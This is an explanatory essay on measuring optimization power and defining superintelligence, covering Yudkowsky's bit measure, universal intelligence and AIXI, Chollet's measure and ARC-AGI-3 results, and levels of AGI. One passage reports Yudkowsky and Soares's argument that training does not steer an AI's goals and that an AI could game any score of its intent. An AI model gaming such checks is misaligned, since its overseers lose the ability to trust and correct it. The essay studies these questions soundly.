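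This works best when preferences are simple and last longer than the period of observation. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most things we find it useful to call optimizers have preferences like that. He also thought we could sometimes recognise good steering without knowing its final purpose, because some intermediate aims are useful for many purposes. For example, someone who found alien cables made of a superb superconductor could see that they were a good way to carry electricity without knowing what the aliens used it for.

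The method fails if the preferences are circular. In evolution, for example, one variant of a gene may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. There is then no ranking to score the outcome against, so the measure applies only to systems whose preferences are consistent to some degree.

### How much better, and where to

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Getting the second-best of three equally likely outcomes always scores 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. To account for these differences, the examiner needs a number for how much the system values each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem in the 1940s about when such numbers exist.

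Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose a small enough change in the odds never reverses a definite preference, and mixing two gambles with the same third one never changes which of them the agent prefers. Then we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

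An agent's choices between gambles determine its utilities. Suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza best and pineapple pizza least, and we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between plain pizza and a gamble with a 70% chance of pepperoni and a 30% chance of pineapple, then plain pizza has a utility of 0.7. The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. We could add 3 to all of Alice's utilities or multiply them by 5, and they would describe the same preferences. So it is meaningless to say that one outcome is twice as good as another, although we can say that the gap in utility between two outcomes is twice as large as the gap between two others.

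This freedom makes it hard to include utilities in optimization power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring every outcome's utility from that of the worst one, but rejects the idea because the score then depends too much on what the worst outcome is. For example, suppose we divide the utility a system achieves by the average utility chance would give, with both measured from the worst outcome. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0, chance would give 5 on average, and the system gets 10, the system does twice as well as chance, which is 1 bit. Adding an impossible catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 to the list of outcomes reduces the ratio to 1,010/1,005, which is less than a hundredth of a bit. The review ends without a measure that its authors find satisfactory.

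Yudkowsky suggested ranking plans rather than outcomes, by asking what share of all possible plans have at least as high an expected utility as the one the system chose. Only the order of the plans matters, so the arbitrary scale of utility doesn't affect the result. The gaps between outcomes still count, because they determine which risks are worth taking. But the examiner has to know what each plan would lead to. If the system understands the world better than the examiner does, a brilliant plan may look mediocre to the examiner. Yudkowsky says the main sign of this would be that the system consistently does better than the examiner expected. Anyone measuring a superintelligence this way would presumably have this problem.

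In the pages accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the theorem for another purpose. They state roughly that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and later theorems of the same kind derive the beliefs as well.) "Inefficient" here means roughly that the agent gives something up and gets nothing in return, or passes up a free gain. In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides that they are sour. If the fox then refused a rabbit's offer to fetch them for almost nothing, he would have either wasted energy jumping or missed grapes he wanted.

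We can check beliefs against the world, but the theorem doesn't restrict what the utilities are. Bob, who loves pineapple and hates pepperoni, may be just as good as Alice at getting the pizza he wants. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that skill at steering doesn't determine the destination. Some of the skill is the same for everyone, which is why a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they will drive. As developers train an AI to be more capable, its predictions become more accurate, but nothing similar moves its goals towards what people think is good.

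The conclusion is sound, and it hardly needs a theorem, since two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war illustrate it. But even if a skilled system could have any goal, some goals may be much more likely than others. The theorem does not establish which goals a particular training method will produce, or whether a given system is consistent enough to have a utility function. So the case for worrying depends on evidence about training. Yudkowsky and Soares make the practical argument that developers can score an AI's predictions against what happens, but have no simple score for whether it is trying to bring about what they want, or none that it could not game.

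### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Stockfish is a chess program that plays better than any human. The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which also accompanies the book, uses Stockfish to explain what we can know about a system that steers better than we do. A person playing against Stockfish 17 can easily predict that it will win, but cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as it does.

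This can happen even though the moves determine the result, because a player can know all the rules of chess without knowing all their consequences. When a much stronger player makes a move that looks like a mistake, the weaker player learns that he had missed something in the position. Most physical processes are different. To predict where billiard balls will come to rest, for example, one normally has to follow every collision. Yudkowsky drew a rule of thumb from this contrast in *Optimization*, using Deep Blue as the example, that it is useful to regard a process as optimizing when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its exact internal state.

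Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to AIs that act in the world. They argue that the smarter these AIs are, the harder it is to predict what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will get to wherever they were steering. For Stockfish, this is a specific prediction, because we know that it is trying to give checkmate and have often seen it succeed. If nobody knows a system's goal, predicting that "it will get what it wants" rules out very little until someone works out the goal from its earlier behaviour.

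The prediction about Stockfish also holds only within the game of chess. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the human could turn the program off, and Stockfish could not stop them. Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence that allowed for such moves. In a real conflict, nothing prevents a player from snatching the opponent's queen off the board, and he considered that creative.

### Telling skill from luck

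If the thief opens the lock with a wild guess, he scores the same 20 bits as a master locksmith, because the formula measures only a single outcome. The obvious fix is to test him on more locks. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as its average score over all possible outcomes, so a random guess at the lock scores about 0.00002 bits.

Random choice can average well above zero. With eight equally likely outcomes, it averages about 1.1 bits, because scores range from 0 to 3. The examiner therefore has to subtract the average score expected from chance. Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for skill, as a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out. Fair roulette leaves none, blackjack leaves a little and chess leaves a great deal.

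Another commenter pointed out a subtler mistake, which is to treat any result that is unlikely by default as evidence of steering. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would manage at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits, which has only one chance in 1,024 of happening by default, is then evidence that there is no optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better. To judge whether an outcome is the work of a powerful mind, we have to compare how likely it would be with such a mind and without one.

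Many of the cases people care about most, such as a war or the founding of a company, can't be repeated. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) proposes a test that works within a single run, which is to disturb the system partway through and see whether it still reaches the same end state. One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program corrects the new number and still ends at 1.414. Similarly, if somebody removes a few walls from a half-built house, the builders put them back. A satellite fails the test because it does not return to its old orbit after a small push.

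Flint accordingly defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it. This definition distinguishes the skilled thief from the lucky one. If the owner secretly changed the combination, a safecracker who listens to the mechanism would still get in, but one who had guessed the old number would not.

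Flint accepts that the definition also includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and treats it as a weak case. The ball will get there despite a shove. A barrier will stop it, while a robot moving the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions include very simple systems like this, even though most people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Flint's test also doesn't give a single number. One system may withstand large disturbances of a few kinds and another small disturbances of many kinds, and it isn't clear which steers better.

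### Who gets the credit

A commenter on *Optimization* said he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but could probably build only a litter on a desert island. Hanson made a point about wealth that Muehlhauser later illustrated with Bill Gates's money. Hanson's point was an early version of the objection that steering is merely power.

Yudkowsky told the first commenter that this was one reason he said "optimization processes" rather than "optimizers". It takes an economy and a history of science to produce a nuclear power station. Flint goes further and measures the whole system, without assuming that it can be divided into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. That division is clear for a robot that moves a vase, but it makes no sense to ask which part of a tree does the growing. Measuring the whole system is a fair way to describe what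 happened, but it doesn't show which of two AI systems is more capable.

A better choice of default would help. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the examiner counts all possible worlds, pressing the first button shows enormous optimization power, although it is no harder to press than the second. If the default is instead pressing one of the two at random, the best possible world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The same method could measure a billionaire's steering ability separately from his wealth, by comparing what he achieves with what spending the same fortune at random would achieve.

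Yudkowsky's own remedy was to divide by the resources used, which gave him the phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" that Muehlhauser later adopted. Without the word "efficient", evolution would count as being as intelligent as human engineers. Evolution produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of trials. In chess, Deep Blue was a supercomputer, and *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish reaches the same rating on a 1994 PC processor, so it steers equally well with far less hardware.

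However, dividing bits by resources gives strange results. Suppose a system tries things at random and keeps the best. After a thousand tries, its best result will typically be in about the top thousandth of all outcomes, which is 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try. After a million tries, it will have about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per try, so by this measure the same method becomes 500 times less intelligent when it runs for longer.

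Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources made little sense, and recommended a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving". But he doubted that economics could replace it, because economists compare unlike things by their market prices, and setting those prices already takes intelligence. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks as better designed than another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs would then have no ranking, such as a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and one that gets 80 bits from two trillion.

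Thinking that somebody has already done is also hard to account for. A commenter on the same post described two tasks. The first is to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second is to write ten million digits that make a pleasant song when a computer plays them as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, yet this task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees at once that a very short program would do it. A mind that could only try strings at random would find it harder than the second. His answer is consistent, but it means that bits measure the size of the target, not how hard it is for a particular mind to hit.

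"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can learn to do both by watching them. Neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky gave a rule for combining scores from different domains. If an examiner added the bits, the task with ten million digits would outweigh everything else a system had done.

Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems. He regarded it as an ideal to approximate, like perfectly rational updating of beliefs on evidence. It gives a precise meaning to the claim that one system steers better than another, but it produces a number only where people can list the outcomes and agree on a default, as in a game.

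### Counting options instead of results

Some researchers who study artificial agents use a measure called empowerment, which doesn't require a goal. It depends on how many different futures an agent could bring about by choosing different actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Someone who has to walk down one of four corridors has 2 bits of empowerment for the next step, and a prisoner chained to a wall has close to none. If chance plays a part, empowerment is the greatest amount of information the agent's actions could carry about what happens afterwards. A roulette player faces many possible futures but has no empowerment over where the ball lands, because no bet affects the ball.

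With empowerment, the examiner no longer has to guess what the agent wants, and a lucky result doesn't raise the score. But the examiner still has to choose how many steps to look ahead and which differences between futures to count. A thief who can turn the dial to any of a million settings has about 20 bits of empowerment over the dial and 1 bit over the door. He has that 1 bit even if he doesn't know the combination, because one of the settings would open the lock. Empowerment depends on an agent's controls, not its skill in using them. A trained pilot and a passenger in the same cockpit seat would have equal empowerment, although only the pilot could land the plane.

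## One score across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a rule for combining results from different domains, which Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky lacked. The rule adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. The total is a numerical version of the informal definition that Legg drew from his collection: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

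### The formula, symbol by symbol

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π as a sum over all the environments μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent π is any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys. After each action, the environment μ returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the player guesses the number of heads and wins a dollar for being right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

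To measure optimization power, an examiner first had to work out the agent's preferences. Legg and Hutter give the agent a reward instead. They treat all agents the way a trainer treats a dog, which can't have a task explained to it but can be fed when it gets something right. An agent that doesn't care about the reward will score badly, however able it is.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they play. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The explorer trails 36 to 90 after 100 rounds but leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to include a parameter for how much later rewards count, so they admitted only environments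 whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent plays. E is the set of all such environments that a computer can simulate, including those that involve chance.

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short loop can print it. Most random strings of that length have a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the string can print them. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. An environment with a K of 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with a K of 5 has a weight of 1/32.

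Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, the wrong answer on an IQ test. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

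An intelligent agent may still do badly on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one, handing it over if the player says yes. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Yes is still the intelligent answer, and a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by luck. Luck of this kind adds little to a score summed over many environments.

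Under this formula, Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess and chess has a small weight. A simple program that records how much reward each action has earned, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. Legg and Hutter, unlike Muehlhauser, do not divide the score by the resources used. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

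### AIXI and the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in earlier work. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with a starting weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the weights of environments that predicted the observation and lowers the others. It then considers all its possible future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A program written for chess may beat AIXI in AIXI's first game, since AIXI has to learn the rules. But no agent has a higher total score over all environments, because AIXI maximises this total.

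Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. To find K for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs will still be running however long we wait, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to work as a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though in practice they can only check for a long list of regularities.

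Universal intelligence can rank systems above human level. But the weights add up to at most 1, and the total reward in each environment is at most 1, so every score is below 1 and, like the log score, cannot keep growing exponentially in an intelligence explosion. Achievements that matter a great deal to people may also barely affect the score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play in that environment would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal that begins with about 300 zeros.

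### Changing the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, and that agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. If K is 3 for the first environment and 5 for the second, A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116 and B scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094. In another language where the two lengths are swapped, A scores 0.041 and B scores 0.141.

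| Language | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.116 | 0.094 |
| Lengths swapped | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.041 | 0.141 |

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. A general-purpose language can run programs from any other with the help of a translator, so changing the language alters K by no more than the length of the translator. A few extra bits hardly matter in the complexity of a long text, but K is in the exponent of the formula for intelligence, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

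*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much damage a bad choice of language can do. For a system that only predicts, it adds a limited number of mistakes. An agent has no such limit, because what it sees depends on what it does. Leike and Hutter constructed a language that gives a very high weight to an environment with a trap. This environment looks like any other as long as the agent obeys some arbitrary rule. Once the agent breaks the rule, it never gets any reward again.

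An AIXI that uses this language will obey the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never disobeys, it never discovers that the punishment was imaginary. If the rule for predicting binary digits gets only every third one right, this AIXI will be right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would make it right half the time.

Such an AIXI can get nearly the lowest possible score when measured in an ordinary language. We can also keep AIXI the same and change the test's language so that AIXI scores close to 0 and some other agent scores close to 1. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score in some language. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

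Without weights, one agent can be called better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, no agent is better than any other in this sense, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes everything else. Bostrom's definition seemed to avoid the problem of weights by using this kind of comparison, but the comparison makes sense only once someone has limited which environments count.

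These proofs show that bad languages exist, but they don't show that sensible languages disagree. Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rate languages by how easily they could simulate one another, and found that the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only languages with a short translator to and from some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference. The rule also might not exclude much. If the trapped AIXI obeys whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, programs written in the ordinary language need only about ten extra bits to run in its language.

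Another option is to change the agent. Tor Lattimore designed a version of AIXI that explores more, and in the long run its average reward approaches the best it could still get, whatever the language. Leike and Hutter point out that it will try actions it knows are probably disastrous, and that it can meet the standard by falling into a trap where nothing better is possible. An examiner who wants to compare two existing systems still has to choose a language, because Lattimore's design fixes only the agent.

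### A test made of random programs

Legg and Hutter expected that an examiner's choice among simple languages would make little difference for highly intelligent machines. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness made a first attempt to find out how the measure behaves in practice, using a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

AIQ avoids calculating K. The examiner generates programs at random, one bit at a time, and uses each as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so shorter programs automatically get more weight. This takes far less computation than calculating complexity directly. According to Legg and Veness, an older test that did so had to run over two trillion programs for a single program of 15 symbols.

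Legg and Veness wrote their environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces a random value. Each program reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

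They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracks the average reward from each action and ignores what it observes. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning which action is best in each situation, did better. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI within the limits of a real computer, scored highest. It lost its advantage in shorter trials because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Letting it plan more carefully always raised its score.

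The results hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered details of the language, such as the number of different symbols a program could use, but these were all versions of BF. They were somewhat encouraged that BF, the first and only language they tried, gave sensible results. That shows the measure can work, but it is little evidence about whether another language would rank the agents in the same order, and they agreed that other languages should be tried.

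They also did not test any people. In 2007, Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness mention an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people and programs learned from rewards in small environments with random connections. The people did no better than simple Q-learning.

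Legg and Veness suspect that those environments had a structure that suits algorithms. They may be right, but AIQ could well have the same problem, since they found many of their own environments incomprehensible once the programs reached about 30 symbols. If a person scores no higher than a program that fills in a table, we can't tell from their scores which of them could build a particle accelerator.

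### Superintelligence as a stretch of the scale

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). The report, published by Google DeepMind, the AI company Legg co-founded, uses universal intelligence as the background to its account of superintelligence. It describes AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds what large groups of human experts can do in virtually every domain of human activity. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which an ASI can approach but never reach.

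As an illustration of the standard, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years using only the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with unlimited tools, they could solve any problem by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

The universal measure supports this account. If intelligence lies on a continuum, AGI and ASI can be regions of it that don't need exact boundaries. And if the continuum has an endpoint far above us, human level is not a natural place for progress to stop. Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal". They don't give a score for a median person, a company or any existing AI system, or explain how to estimate one. They say there must be a significant difference in score between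 AGI and ASI, but no one can check whether a system meets this condition. In practice, the definition relies entirely on the comparison with groups of experts.

The two standards could also give different results. The definition of ASI concerns tasks that people care about, while the universal measure covers all computable tasks and gives the most weight to those a short program can describe. A system that came to outperform every research institute in the world could gain less universal intelligence than one that got better at short abstract puzzles. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this range too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest, but they warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI. A softer version would keep all the tasks and give more weight to the ones that matter to people, though someone would have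 to decide which ones those are.

They treat the choice of programming language similarly. They note that theorists often consider it irrelevant, because the translator has a fixed length, but concede that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. This is sensible advice for building a useful system, but as a way of measuring intelligence, it makes the standard depend on which records people happen to have kept. Legg and Hutter had wanted a measure that did not depend on any culture or species.

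AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it should be compared with the method of training a language model rather than with a trained model. Alternatively, a trained model can be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Genewein and colleagues say that a large trained model may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but that AIXI must eventually do better as the set of tasks becomes broader.

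AIXI is also an odd model of a machine somebody might build. Its hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of them can describe a world that contains it. A real machine runs on hardware that its own actions could damage or improve. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this problem.

Genewein and colleagues also use the theory to ask whether today's methods could lead to superintelligence. AIXI consists of an ideal predictor and a planner that uses its predictions. In theory, training a language model on vast amounts of text approximates the ideal predictor as well as limited resources allow. Adding a planner would then give something like AIXI. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

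The theory also does not imply a fast take-off. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to produce steady gains in intelligence. More sophisticated methods exist, but how quickly a real system could raise its score depends on how good the algorithms turn out to be, and the definition does not determine that.

### Is a simple world more likely?

The weights in the formula rest on Occam's razor, which Dominitz and Manski (2025) dispute in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but as economists who study how to make decisions with incomplete data, they reject the preference for simple environments. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Machine-learning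 researchers have good arguments for simple models, based on how well a model generalises from its training data and how much computing it needs, but these arguments don't show that the world is simple.

American election polls, for example, commonly get responses from fewer than 2% of the people contacted, as Dominitz and Manski note. A pollster could assume that everyone else would have answered in the same way, which is about the simplest assumption available. If it is false, polling ten times as many people with the same response rate will not reveal the error. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would presumably make this assumption and keep making it, because nothing in its data counts against it. Dominitz and Manski would prefer that the pollster make weaker assumptions and report a range of possible results.

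Some of their criticism does not apply to Legg and Hutter. K measures simplicity exactly once we have chosen a language, so the vagueness lies in that choice. AIXI also keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence and gives the simpler ones more weight, rather than picking the simplest and discarding the others.

There is also a mathematical reason for some preference for simpler environments. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, so for the weights of infinitely many environments to add up to a finite total, nearly all of the complicated ones must have very small weights. But this does not require the weight to halve with every extra bit or favour one language over another, so the objection still applies to the specific weights in the formula.

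### Too many tasks

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that a definition covering everything computable is infeasible for two reasons. First, a system has limited energy, so dividing it among infinitely many tasks leaves practically none for each. A system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better at them. Second, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no single learning method is best for every problem. The paper also questions whether an infeasible goal is useful to the field.

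The theorem depends on treating all problems as equally important, which Legg and Hutter's weights do not do, so it is less of a threat than it looks. Leike and Hutter also prove that an ordinary program can get as close as we like to AIXI's score. The program only has to store what AIXI would do for a large enough number of steps, because with the discounting they use, later rewards hardly affect the total. Such a table would be far too big to build, so the paper is right about feasibility in practice. But a measure can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. Engineers measure temperature from absolute zero, although no refrigerator reaches it. A greater weakness is that nobody can measure the systems we have on this scale.

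### Efficiency in learning new skills

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure, which defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. It takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differed from those it had seen before. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. The first scores far higher on Chollet's measure. Fast learning also raises an agent's universal intelligence score, but only because an agent that learns sooner collects more reward.

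Chollet's definition makes it harder to mistake stored knowledge for intelligence. A developer can raise a score by building in the answers or adding more practice, and neither counts as intelligence under this definition. The definition also gives up the claim to cover everything computable. Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", which the February 2026 paper on specialization treats as a contradiction in terms. The narrower scope seems a small drawback for a definition that someone can test. The same paper argues for definitions based on learning over those based on performance, because an examiner can measure how fast a system adapts to a new task.

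The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tests this kind of ability with a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. A system has to work out how to succeed in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about half a percent, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

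In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what information is available to the model at each step. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which does not favour any one company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

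Astra's scores under the two harnesses differ by 37 points, which is more than the 33 points between its lower score and that of Claude Opus 5. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, which is reasonable because otherwise the comparison would partly be between harnesses. Someone who wants to know what OpenAI's whole system can do has good reason to look at 99.9%. Chollet's definition would also require knowing how much of the improvement the designers supplied in advance, which neither percentage measures. Because people can already solve every environment and there is little room above 99.9%, the benchmark can't measure whether a system with that score learns much better than people do.

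## Superintelligence defined by comparison with people and organisations

Most people who use the word "superintelligence" compare machines with people rather than with an ideal agent such as AIXI. This comparison is easier to make, because an examiner can give a person and a machine the same task and see which does it better. But the examiner has to decide which people to test, how many may work together, how long they get, and how large a lead the machine needs. Definitions that sound alike often differ on these points.

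### Levels of AGI

*Position* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and other researchers then at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. From Level 2 upwards, the paper compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so it compares a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The table shows the levels, with the highest as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

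| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None at the time |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None at the time |
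| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None at the time |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence; none at the time |

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1 because it was competent at short essays and simple programs but not at mathematics or getting facts right. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so that rating is a poor guide to current ones.

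Even a Level 2 general system would be unlike any person, although the levels sound as if they describe people of increasing ability. Nobody is at once an average tax lawyer, an average programmer and an average translator of Finnish, but a Level 2 system would be all of these and much else. It would have a wider range of skills than any individual long before it outperformed the best specialists in their own fields.

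Level 5, superintelligence, is less demanding than it sounds. Read literally, the rule about "most" tasks would admit a system that beat everyone at 501 tasks out of 1,000 and did the other 499 no better than a beginner. That system would fall well short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Level 5 also has no upper limit, so the scheme, like an IQ test, can't rank two systems that both beat everyone.

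Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart reply in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that no list of tasks is neutral, because someone has to decide which abilities are worth having. They find it odd that Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which are no harder to test than mental ones. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once suggested testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues explain that most definitions concentrate on mental tasks and that robots lag behind other AI. That is a reason to measure physical and mental abilities separately, but leaving out physical tasks means that a system rated as a superintelligence (Level 5) might be unable to make coffee.

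Even with a fixed list of tasks, people could disagree about how to score them. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, gives the example of DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It might rate as Virtuoso because 99% of people could not draw what it draws, or as Emerging because it draws people with deformed hands, a mistake no human artist would make. Morris and colleagues accept that clear ratings will need a standard set of tests, which they did not supply.

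### Experts with a time limit

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 to compare machines with people working for a limited time. A *t*-AGI is a system that outperforms most experts given time *t* on most mental tasks. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and ungrammatical sentences. A one-hour AGI would have to diagnose patients and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought that a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, since people can nearly always divide longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into shorter ones.

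The time limit applies only to the people, so a machine could spend a week on a one-hour task and still count as a one-hour AGI if its answer was better than theirs. Ngo did not expect this to matter much, because he thought a system that could do a task at all could usually do it with few resources.

A commenter objected that the time limit doesn't count what people learned beforehand. The physicist Edward Witten could answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only because he had thought about the subject for decades. Ngo replied that it is unfair to ask a machine questions that an expert has been studying, and that the examiner should set the research itself as the task. His answer seems reasonable, but it makes the value of *t* for a task depend on how much preparation the examiner counts.

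The same commenter doubted that tasks that take a person equally long are equally hard for machines. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, and so might working out how to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. He expected AI to manage the summary fairly soon but thought the design work would need new algorithms. Ngo agreed that machines would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, though he expected a smaller gap between the tasks than the commenter did. If the gap is large, a single value of *t* describes a system poorly.

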